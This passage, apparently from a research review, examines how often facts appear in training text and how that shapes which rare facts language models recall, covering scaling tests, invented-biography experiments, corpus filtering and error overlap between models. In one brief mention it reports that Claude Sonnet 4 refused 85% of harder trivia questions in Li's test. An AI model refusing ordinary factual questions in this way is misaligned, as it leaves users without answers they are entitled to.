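Larger models know more in nearly all of these comparisons. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size. Among ten *open-weight* models (ones that anyone can download), Giordano and Razniewski found a correlation of 0.85 between log size and a combined score for precision and recall. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but scored below a Gemma model with 12 billion.

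*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on 1,094 questions about long-tail facts, each with more than one correct answer. Open-weight models with under 10 billion parameters gave all the correct answers 5.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.4% for the best model with over a trillion parameters.

Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes are the broadest test of the relationship, covering 201 models with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. A language model wrote most of the easier questions. The harder ones mostly ask for facts from Wikidata, such as the year a museum was founded, or for a computer scientist's research area and a paper, system, institution or co-author as evidence. A model's overall score is the average of its tier scores. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points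 to the overall score.

Li assigned the tiers by testing six reference models of increasing size. A question went into tier 3, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. Questions that all six got wrong went into tier 7. Li discarded the roughly 15% of questions on which a smaller reference model succeeded and a larger one failed.

| Tier | Smallest reference model to answer correctly | Points gained in this tier per tenfold increase in size |
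|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

The 16 points are an average, and the figure varies widely between tiers. Extra size makes the most difference in the middle tiers, because most models already get the tier 1 facts right and hardly any get the tier 7 facts right.

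This way of assigning tiers also produces much of the result. By definition, the smallest reference model gets tier 1 right and everything else wrong, so it scores one-seventh. Kimi K2.5, which is about 2,000 times larger (3.3 tenfold increases), gets the first five tiers right and scores five-sevenths, or 57 points more. The rules alone therefore produce a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase in size among the reference models, close to the 16 that Li measured. A different set of reference models could have given a different number.

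Most of the other 88 models are close to the same line, although the rules do not force them to be. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from its score, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size. This is good evidence that models of similar size know similar amounts, even when they come from different developers, but much weaker evidence that they know the *same* facts. Li discarded the questions that only a smaller reference model got right, which were the clearest cases of a larger model lacking something a smaller one knew.

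The tiers correspond only loosely to rarity in the ordinary sense. The median computer scientist had 6,859 citations in tier 3 and 325 in tier 7. On average, models recognised 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000.

Fame also helped more with names than with founding years. Models gave the names of obscure institutions and places 30% of the time and those of prominent ones 73% of the time. For founding years, the rate rose only from 26% to 47%. Li suggests that this is because every mention of a famous bridge includes its name, but only a small fraction include its opening year.

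### Newer models of the same size

Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The top of the 95% confidence interval is about four points a year. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test that depends more on reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about two points a month.

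The finding of no gain over time has held up better than the rest of the study. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-analysed the study's first version and flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. They also found that the code didn't score models the way the paper described. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. But they still found no gain over time in any variation they tried, including when they left out the open-weight reference models.

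Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days, and that the paper was premature. The figures here for Li's test come from a revised version, which removes 89 faulty questions and no longer deducts points for wrong answers.

Training data could still make a difference despite this result, because developers may have used the extra training of recent years to improve reasoning and coding rather than to teach models about museums. Refusals also complicate comparisons between generations, because Li's score counts them as misses. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, but Sonnet 4 refused 85% of tier 5 questions, while the older model refused 15%.

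### Whether the 2022 extrapolation held up

Kandpal and colleagues extended their line for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is more than five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, but the line was based on models that differed in size by a factor of only about 300. The estimate also varied between model families and question sets, and the paper's introduction gives 10^15 as an example instead. Human accuracy was a demanding standard because the people had the relevant text in front of them, while the model would have to answer from memory.

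Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly on the leading commercial models without their training text. Indirect evidence suggests that 10^18 parameters was far too high. Li's revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 5 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Even the top of that range is less than 1/60,000 of 10^18. Yet GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the tier 6 questions, which Li had selected because the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 got them wrong. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the three strongest models almost always gave at least one correct answer to a long-tail question.

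The extrapolation assumed that only model size would change, but developers also began training on much more text. Kandpal and colleagues wrote that the largest models of the time were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while the public corpus that Mozafari and colleagues later studied has 7.4 trillion. A fact with 50 relevant documents in BLOOM's corpus could have several hundred in a corpus of that size, and on Kandpal and colleagues' curve, accuracy rises by about ten points when the number of relevant documents grows tenfold. Li's finding of no progress at a fixed size doesn't contradict this, since it covers only models released after September 2023.

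Newer models can also reason before answering, whereas BLOOM had to answer immediately. Calderon and colleagues argue that the main obstacle for leading models is now recalling rare facts, not storing them. If so, a line based only on size leaves out one way models can improve. In Li's test, however, reasoning raised scores by only 2.3 points on average and made no difference in tier 7.

The general pattern behind the extrapolation has held up better than the extrapolated number. Accuracy still rises roughly with the logarithm of model size. Larger models know much rarer facts than smaller ones, but even the largest still miss many. The best models answered only 22–28% of tier 7 questions correctly, and Li thinks some of those answers were lucky guesses.

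### Supplying the document

A model's accuracy depends much less on how often a fact appeared in training if the model can read the answer in a document. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo a passage containing the answer, accuracy improved most on the rarest questions. Three paragraphs from a keyword search of Wikipedia also helped at every level of rarity, although the search was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph for rarer facts. Search can worsen answers about famous entities. In *CRAG* (2024), a test of question answering with search, simple retrieval raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 7 points for torso entities and 6 for tail entities, but lowered it by 4 for head entities.

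## Training experiments that vary how often a fact appears

Frequent facts may also be easier to guess than rare ones, or appear in clearer sources. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers need to change how often a fact appears and then train a model on the altered text.

### Deleting documents from a real corpus

Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text, and then trained a second model on C4 with some documents removed. They grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents each had, sampled 100 questions from each group, and removed every document relevant to any of them, which was about 30% of the corpus.

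The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents cause the better answers. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that had few. This is expected, because the first model got most of those questions wrong even with the documents, so removing them could not lower accuracy much.

The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but results on those questions reflect both the deletions and the shorter training. The untouched questions would have shown the effect of shorter training alone. Since the general decline was slight and the losses on questions with many supporting documents were large, the conclusion probably holds for common facts. The experiment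 gives little information about rare facts, because the first model already knew so little about them.

### Adding invented people

The alternative is to add facts that no model could have been trained on before. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. A program picks a name from 160 million combinations and randomly picks a birth date, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 subjects and one of 263 employers. The employer determines the sixth attribute, the city where the person works. The program then writes six sentences in random order, choosing each from about 50 templates.

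Because the values are random, the model can't do well by guessing a person's birthplace from their name. The researchers also know how much there is to learn, about 48 bits per person in addition to the name, so they can use the model's prediction errors to estimate how many bits it has stored.

Each appearance of a fact in training counts as one *exposure*. With 1,000 exposures per fact, models of between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about two bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about one. For a model with 100 million parameters, that is the difference between the full biographies of about 3.8 million people and about 1.9 million. (*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, but for synthetic sequences rather than biographies.)

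Everyone appeared equally often in these runs, so they compare long training with short training. A rare fact in a web corpus has a further disadvantage, because it is mixed with enormous amounts of other text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by making the biographies one-eighth of the training text. The rest was "junk", which in the main version consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all.

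| Other seven-eighths of the text | Exposures per useful fact | Useful facts stored, compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 5% |
| 100 million people | 300 | 33% |
| 100 million people | 600 | 67% |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 77% |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | 100% |
| 100 million people, with a marker on the useful text | 100 | 50% |
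| 100 million people, with a marker on the useful text | 300 | 100% |

The junk consisted of long-tail facts, so it seems that such facts can slow the learning of other facts without being learned themselves. The junk can't have used up the model's capacity, because the model learned almost nothing from it. More exposures also made up for most of the loss, which suggests that the junk mainly slowed learning.

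The marker was a special symbol at the start of each useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to starting every Wikipedia paragraph with "wikipedia.org". The model could learn that text with the symbol was worth memorising without being told what the symbol meant. Two developers could therefore train on the same documents and get models that know different amounts, if only one of them labels the sources.

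### Why the wording of the mentions matters

Repeating a fact in identical wording helps a model much less than stating it in many different ways. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single fixed biography and repeated it 1,000 times, the models still stored nearly two bits per parameter. But in their earlier work, models trained this way could recite the biographies and answer almost no questions about them, even after further training on questions and answers about half of the people and testing on the other half. With varied wording, models could answer the test questions about nearly everything they had memorised.

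*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require applying a fact or combining it with another. Models trained on restatements and examples did better than models trained repeatedly on the same sentence. But variety can have a drawback in a very small model. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters trained on the same facts as biographies and as question-and-answer pairs, and the two formats competed for the model's capacity.

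Seeing a fact in one language may barely help a model answer questions about it in another. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added 2,048 invented facts to bilingual training text, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. In tests with one language, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, much like the curve that Kandpal and colleagues found for real facts. But for an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, an exposure in one language counted as only 0.9% of an exposure in the other. By that measure, 1,000 Arabic documents help with an English question about as much as nine English ones. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%.

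Gaber and colleagues traced this to the separate vocabularies. Nothing transferred even between two copies of English when every word fragment had a different code in each copy. Languages with the same alphabet share many fragments, so facts may transfer better between Dutch and English than between Arabic and English. Still, an entity that is famous in one language can be rare in another.

### How models forget between mentions

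In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts through training. They resumed the training of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model family, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and inserted passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, others ten times in identical form, and others in ten different wordings, with 100 training steps between exposures.

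The probability of the correct completion jumped after each exposure to a fact, then fell as training moved on to other text. It fell quickly at first and then more slowly, so that each doubling of the time since the last exposure removed about the same share of the gain. Identical copies produced bigger jumps than paraphrases, but those gains also faded faster. By the end of the experiment, the probability was about the same with either method.

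The larger model learned more from each exposure. A model that had already seen 1.5 trillion tokens did not clearly learn more from each exposure than one that had seen 170 billion. Chang and colleagues therefore think that long training helps by supplying more exposures rather than by making the model a better learner.

They also propose a *learnability threshold*, the longest interval between mentions at which a model can still learn a fact. If the gain from one mention disappears before the next, the gains never build up. The rate of mentions would then matter more than the total. Doubling a corpus with the same mix of text would double the number of documents that mention a fact but leave the intervals between them unchanged, so a fact whose mentions are too far apart would stay unlearned however long training continued.

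The threshold is a hypothesis that depends on how one extends the measured curve. Chang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the remaining gain against the logarithm of time. That line must eventually reach zero, but the real curve might flatten out and leave a small permanent gain. They acknowledge that the true threshold may differ from their estimates and vary between kinds of fact.

Training settings also affect forgetting. When Chang and colleagues reduced the number of text sequences per training step from 2,048 to 128, the estimated threshold became dozens of times shorter. Models trained on identical text could therefore retain different rare facts.

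Additional training on rare entities doesn't easily repair the gaps. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers took models that had already been trained and trained them further on documents about particular entities. The strongest predictor of whether the models learned the new information was how often the entity had appeared in the original training. They learned little about rare entities, and nothing lasting about several of them. One model with a billion parameters was trained on its documents for 100 passes. Its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although its prediction error on the text kept falling and then levelled off.

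### The plateau before recall appears

A model also has to learn how to recall facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a 44-million-parameter model on invented biographies and tested it on wordings it had not seen used for that particular person. The model quickly learned which birthplaces, universities and employers were common overall. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at the level of a model that knows nothing about any individual. It started to connect particular people with their attributes only after this plateau.

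During the plateau, the model was developing the internal connections that carry information from a person's name to the place where it predicts the attribute. Before those connections exist, an error in predicting a birthplace does little to adjust the parts of the network that process the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by restarting training with a trained model's *attention patterns*, which determine the earlier words a model draws on at each point, and found that the plateau disappeared.

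The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and making some people appear more often than others shortened it. The model could learn the general method of recall from the frequent people and then apply it to everyone else. But it learned facts about the rarest people more slowly, since they took up less of the text. In a real corpus, the model presumably learns the method early from famous entities, so the plateau probably doesn't explain why a large, fully trained model fails on an obscure organ builder.

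At first, the model in this experiment spread its probability over the possible values according to how common they were. As soon as it began to recall facts about people in its training text, it also began to make confident wrong predictions about people who were not in the text, though it was less confident about them than about the people who were. At least in this small model, these errors appeared without any post-training to encourage guessing.

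### A threshold in the mix of text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text, varying the biographies' share of the mixture and the size of the model. Below a certain share, the model recalled almost none of the biographies, even after about 3,000 exposures to each. Above that share, recall rose rapidly. Increasing the model's size while holding the share fixed produced a similar jump in recall.

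Gu and colleagues explain this as a *knapsack problem*, the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. The model has limited capacity, and training favours whatever reduces prediction error most per bit stored. The first bits of general language knowledge are very useful, and later ones are less so.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the least useful bit of language knowledge in a small model is worth as much as a bit of biography that appears five times per billion words. The model would not store biographies that appear four times per billion words, and longer training wouldn't change this, because the rate would stay the same. It would store biographies that appear six times per billion words, giving up some language knowledge to make room. In a larger model, the least useful bit of language knowledge might be worth only as much as a bit of biography that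 appears twice per billion words, so the model would store both kinds of biography.

This extends the earlier capacity argument, since facts compete for a model's capacity with everything else in the corpus as well as with each other. It implies that a fact should need to appear less often for a larger model to learn it, and Gu and colleagues also found this pattern in real models' answers to PopQA.

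Forgetting and competition for capacity both make the rate of mentions matter, but they suggest different remedies. Larger training batches should help if the model forgets a fact between mentions, but not if its capacity is better used on other data. The failure after 3,000 exposures fits competition better than slow learning, because more exposures largely overcame slow learning in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk data.

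### Rare and common facts in one model

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained the same model on facts that appeared at very different frequencies. They divided 20,000 invented people into nine equal groups. Each person in the first group appeared once, each person in the second appeared twice, and the count kept doubling up to 256 in the ninth. The biographies were scattered through educational web text and made up 7% of the total of about a billion tokens.

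A model with about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer in its training data. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as the number of exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100. Since everything except the number of exposures was random, this is clear evidence that frequency alone can raise recall steeply.

Lu and Zhang were mainly interested in reducing the computing power needed for training, which developers can do by using less precise numbers. Developers usually check the result by measuring *loss*, the average prediction error over all the text. When most of the calculations used 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, loss on web text rose by only 2%, but the model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. Part of this gap arose because the model also used the less precise numbers during the test. When both models were tested with 16-bit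 numbers, it needed 1.3 times as many exposures.

Two models can have almost the same loss but differ in how many rare facts they know, because loss weights each fact in proportion to how often it appears. In a version of the experiment with only biographies, half of the words that stated a fact were about people who appeared 256 times, and both models knew those people.

### From small models to large ones

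Most of the models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) notes that models with 163 million parameters can't reliably learn long-tail facts from natural text alone, so the researchers added synthetic text. Larger models also need fewer exposures to learn a fact, so the figure of eight exposures from Lu and Zhang's experiment doesn't apply to a model with a trillion parameters. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models have encoded most facts from even the least-viewed Wikipedia pages in their test.

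*It's All Training* (2026) reports that predictions about capacity from controlled experiments also hold for general-purpose models. However, those models were trained on synthetic text built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, which is more like the data in the experiments than like web text.

Each biography also states its facts outright, whereas only a third of the documents that Kandpal and colleagues sampled contained enough information to answer the question. At that rate, 100 exposures in an experiment correspond to about 300 relevant documents. Lu and Zhang also spread the mentions evenly through training, while real mentions may come in bursts. However, real facts have patterns that make them easier to learn or guess than a random birthplace. The experiments therefore support the general pattern of repetition, fading and competition better than they support any particular number of mentions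 needed to learn a fact.

### Two models with overlapping training text

None of these studies trained two models on overlapping corpora and compared which facts each one missed. Kandpal and colleagues came closest, since their second model trained on about 70% of the first one's documents. But they compared the two only on questions whose documents they had deliberately deleted from the second model's training text. Lu and Zhang trained six models in each main condition on the same facts in the same order, with different random starting points. Their main results show recall for each number of exposures, but not how much the models overlapped in the facts they missed.

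Recall figures alone don't show whether different models miss the same facts. Suppose two models each recall half of the facts that appeared 32 times. If chance decides which facts each model retains, both will miss about 25% of these facts. If some facts are harder for every model, perhaps because of a confusing name or badly spaced mentions, both could miss as many as 50%. The overlap would be much less uncertain for facts that appeared once, because two models that recall almost none of them must share nearly all of their misses.

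## Whether different web corpora are thin on the same entities

Developers rarely train on identical text. But if facts that are rare in one corpus are also rare in the others, their models should still fail to learn many of the same facts.

### Five corpora compared

Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each TriviaQA question in five English text collections:

- the English part of ROOTS, the corpus behind BLOOM (490 gigabytes)
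- The Pile, a mix of 22 sources (825 gigabytes)
- C4 (305 gigabytes)
- OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to (39 gigabytes)
- a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018

They then calculated the rank correlation between the counts for each pair.

| | The Pile | C4 | OpenWebText | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| The Pile | | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
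| C4 | | | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| OpenWebText | | | | 0.91 |

These are very high correlations. An example with five facts and invented counts shows what they measure:

| Fact | Documents in corpus A | Documents in corpus B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dante's birthplace | 40,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 1 |
| A footballer's first club | 3,000 | 700 | 2 | 2 |
| A museum's founding year | 200 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
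| A bridge's architect | 30 | 45 | 4 | 3 |
| Joost Hemmelrik's birthplace | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

To get the correlation, we square the difference between each fact's two ranks and add up the squares. Only the museum and the bridge differ in rank, by one each, so the total is 2. For n facts, the correlation is 1 − 6 × total ÷ (n³ − n), which here is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

The correlation depends on the order of the counts, not their size. Corpus B has far fewer documents about most of these facts, so a model trained on it would probably know less, but the order is nearly the same in both corpora. The correlation can also be high even if the corpora disagree about rare facts. For the three rarest facts alone, it is only 0.5.

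Kandpal and colleagues concluded that adding more varied sources would do little for rare facts, because the sources cover the same things.

### What the correlations leave out

Kandpal and colleagues excluded questions with a count of zero. This matters especially here, because a fact present in one corpus and absent from another is the clearest kind of difference in coverage.

Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024), in *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, show how much dropping absent items can change a correlation. They compared the number of Google hits for a set of phrases with their counts in several corpora. The rank correlation was only 0.58 for BookCorpus, a small collection of books that lacks many of the phrases. Leaving out the missing phrases raised it to as much as 0.88. Researchers still commonly exclude zero counts. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*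 (2026) does so partly because zero has no logarithm.

The correlations with Google hits were between 0.954 and 0.961 for C4, The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma, which are all much larger than BookCorpus. Two rankings that each correlate at 0.954 with a third must correlate with each other at 0.82 or more, so these four corpora rank the phrases similarly. But these correlations partly reflect the length of the phrases, which range from "the film" to "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force", because any large corpus will contain the first far more often.

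Trivia questions also tend to be about fairly well-known things. He et al. used a much broader set of entities and found a rank correlation of only 0.255 between an entity's mentions in Dolma and its number of records in Wikidata. This shows that two very large collections can have little information about quite different entities. It doesn't contradict the results for text corpora, because it compares text with a database.

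The five corpora are not fully independent. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found in *What's In My Big Data?* that half of the distinct documents in OpenWebText are also in The Pile, which includes OpenWebText as a source. ROOTS includes Wikipedia, according to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023). Kandpal and colleagues also used the same software to match names in all five corpora, so if it matched an obscure person to a famous namesake in one, it probably did so in the others.

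All five corpora are in English and date from 2022 or earlier. The correlations are therefore good evidence that moderately well-known facts rank similarly across older English corpora, but much weaker evidence about the rarest facts or current corpora.

### Common sources

Most open corpora come largely from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web and lets anyone download the results. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one recent corpus, Dolma 3, whose main training mix is 76.1% Common Crawl, 13.6% academic PDFs, and only 0.04% Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. Wikipedia's influence is probably greater than its share of the mix, because many other sites copy or paraphrase it.

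Developers discard most of what Common Crawl collects. For Dolma 3, the numbers were:

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Original Common Crawl text | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the main training mix | 3.15 billion |

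The rule-based filters remove spam, adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages with too many symbols, and pages with no English. Much of what deduplication later removes is no loss, since Common Crawl copies the same page many times. But removing near-copies can make a fact rarer. If 50 sites reprint one press release about an organ builder, the corpus may keep a single copy. A famous person's birthplace survives deduplication because many different texts mention it.

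Other developers use similar filters. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the filters for FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus, also include a blocklist of sites, an English-only rule and tests for repetition. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), filters modelled on those of another corpus, RefinedWeb, left 13% of a sample of Common Crawl text. The developers of DCLM-Baseline, another widely used corpus, started with RefinedWeb's filters and added a quality filter.

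### How quality filters can make a fact rare

Many developers also use a *quality classifier*, a small program that scores each page. As *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains, they train it to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web text, then keep the highest-scoring pages. Which pages they keep depends on which documents they consider good.

For DCLM, the good examples were instructions with responses, and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, a language model rated pages for educational value. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Nemotron-CC* that each approach removes about 90% of the data. A local history society's list of organ builders probably resembles neither kind of good example used for DCLM, so a fact can be rarer in the filtered corpus than it was on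 the web.

Privacy filters can have a similar effect on obscure people. The developers of Dolma 3 removed PDFs that linked biographical or employment details to a named person, unless the document was a type meant for the public. These filters removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

But different classifiers choose quite different pages. Su and colleagues found that the top 1,000 web domains chosen by the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers had only 368 in common. Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues (2024), in *Zyda-2*, searched a larger version of FineWeb-Edu for near-copies of DCLM documents and found matches for only about 13% of DCLM, measured in tokens. This probably understates the overlap, because the two corpora's developers used different software to extract text from web pages. Elazar and colleagues suspect that formatting differences explain a more extreme case, in which C4 documents made up only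 0.04% of a corpus ten times larger than C4 and drawn from much the same source.

The rarest facts will usually be missing from both of two corpora even if the corpora share no documents, as the statistical argument implies. Similar filters matter most for facts that are uncommon but not extremely rare. Suppose 20 web pages state a fact, and each of two corpora contains a tenth of all web pages. If each tenth is chosen independently at random and the first corpus lacks the fact, the second has only a 12% chance of lacking it too. But if both developers use the same filter, they keep the same pages, so any fact missing from one corpus is missing from the other.

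Developers also treat duplicates differently, which changes how often a model sees a fact. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) removes duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot but not between snapshots, because broader removal did not improve the models. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear many times. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that removing near-copies across all of DCLM-Baseline would eliminate 85% of its documents. Dolma 3's developers removed duplicates across the whole collection, then repeated only the pages they rated highly.

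### Questions built from discarded text

*Blind Men and the Elephant* draws ElephantBench, its set of multiple-answer questions, from web text that DCLM's quality classifier scored below the usual cut-off. The researchers used language models to find pages with conflicting accounts of a fact, write questions about the conflicts, and check the answers against other sources. Human reviewers then made the final selection.

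One question asks for Mother Teresa's birth date. Some sources give 26 August 1910, and others give the 27th, the day of her baptism. A model gets full credit for giving both dates, partial credit for one, and none if it gives neither or adds a wrong one.

The researchers then counted how many other documents in the same public collection supported each answer. They estimated how the results of 32 models changed, in percentage points, when one of the two counts rose by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale and the other stayed the same.

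| Count that rises | Both answers | One answer | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with the more common answer | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| Documents with the less common answer | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

There were fewer complete failures when more documents contained the common answer, and more models gave both answers when more documents contained the less common one. For example, sources list the price of the Freedom 251, an Indian smartphone, as either $4 or $7. Twenty-four models gave one of the prices, almost always $4, and none gave both. On 206 of the questions, no model gave every documented answer.

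This collection's document counts helped to predict the results of the 32 models, even though the models came from many developers who did not necessarily train on it. This suggests that the models' training corpora have broadly similar patterns of coverage. The evidence is indirect, however, because the results are averages over all the models and a better-known fact may be easier to recall for other reasons.

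ElephantBench also shows less about filtering than its use of discarded text might suggest. The researchers kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported each answer, which excluded any fact found only in the discarded text. A quality filter removes pages rather than individual facts, and many of the remaining facts must also have appeared on pages that developers kept. The three strongest models failed completely on only 2–3% of the questions.

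### What could make corpora differ

Language is probably the most important difference between the corpora. The filters for FineWeb and Dolma 3 would remove a Dutch page about Joost Hemmelrik, while a multilingual corpus might keep it. Gaber and colleagues found that models can transfer surprisingly little factual knowledge between languages.

Corpora in the same language can differ too. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) combined seven public Arabic corpora and found that over 40% of the tokens were duplicates. But about 73% of the 179 million distinct documents appeared in only one of the seven corpora. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of pages and PDFs from German academic websites, 88% of documents had no likely match in any of three other German datasets.

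Developers also differ in which websites they can access. The PDFs in Dolma 3 came from its developers' own crawler, which obeyed sites' instructions not to crawl them and did not bypass paywalls. A developer that pays for a newspaper's archive could have thousands of articles about local people that others lack. Corpora would also differ if a site blocked one company's crawler but not another's.

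The collection date matters most for people and events that recently became known. Dolma 3 contains web pages collected up to the end of 2024 but a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Someone whose Wikipedia article first appeared in 2024 could therefore be in the web pages but not in the Wikipedia copy.

Finally, some developers add *synthetic text*, which is written by a language model. It makes up 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC. Su and colleagues had a model turn the highest-rated pages into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. They also had it rewrite the lowest-rated pages in the style of Wikipedia, but they left the large middle group unchanged. Varied wording helps models recall facts, so two developers who start with the same pages but rewrite them differently could get models that know different things. But rewriting adds few new facts and can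 lose some. Su and colleagues split long documents into pieces because the model tended to leave out details when given too much text at once.

### The corpora of leading models

Leading developers do not publish their training corpora. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, explained how the company filtered Common Crawl, but in 2023 Elazar and colleagues wrote that the developers of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their data. Because developers keep their corpora private, *Blind Men and the Elephant* uses a public collection as a stand-in. Researchers can therefore only infer, from open corpora and the models' answers, that the corpora behind today's leading models are thin on the same entities.

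## Whether different models miss the same facts

Models should miss many of the same facts, both because they train on similar corpora and because their storage is limited. Researchers test this by asking several models the same questions and comparing the results question by question. Two models that make many mistakes will miss some of the same questions by chance, so the comparison needs a baseline for chance overlap.

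### How much overlap to expect

Suppose two models each miss 40 of 100 questions. If their misses are unrelated, the second model will miss about 40% of the 40 questions the first model missed, so they will share about 16 misses. The *Jaccard similarity*, a common measure of overlap, is the number of questions both models missed divided by the number that at least one missed. Here, at least one model misses about 64 questions (40 + 40 − 16), so the Jaccard similarity is about 16/64, or 25%.

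Now suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that each model misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each model still misses 40 of the 100 questions, but they now miss about 25 of the same ones, nearly all of them hard, and the Jaccard similarity rises to 45%. The overlap increases only because the same questions are hard for both models.

A *chance-corrected* score shows how far the overlap exceeds coincidence. In the second example, the models share 9 more misses than the expected 16. They could have shared at most 24 more, since each missed only 40, so the corrected overlap is 9/24, or 0.38. A score of 0 means coincidence, and a score of 1 means that one model's misses all fall within the other's. (For the narrower question of whether models give the same wrong answer, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language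 Models* (2026) also corrects for how strongly each question attracts models to one answer.)

A high overlap in errors, even after correcting for chance, doesn't prove that models lack the same knowledge. *FinGREAT* (2026) compares 44 models on labelling 483 passages from financial documents. Two equally accurate models from different developers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, shared 27 errors. Their totals work out at 35 errors each, so they would have shared only two or three by chance. But the models were given the passages to read, so ambiguous passages could have caused the shared errors without any gap in what the models know.

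Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested how much of the overlap in models' errors can be explained by question difficulty. The study used 24 models from ten families and 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Ali gave each model a skill score and each question a difficulty score, then looked for groups of questions that models got right or wrong together more often than those scores predicted.

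The largest such pattern came from bias toward particular answer letters, mainly that of one small model that answered "A" 81% of the time. Ali then reordered the options and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the correct answer in each of the four positions. The remaining pattern was barely significant, and it disappeared when one model from each of two pairs of near-identical releases was excluded.

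On exam questions, question difficulty and model skill explain nearly all the joint misses that this test can detect. Models could still share gaps, because a question about a fact that is rare in every corpus is hard for every model. Correcting for difficulty therefore also removes much of the effect of rarity.

### Thirty models and 8,640 quiz questions

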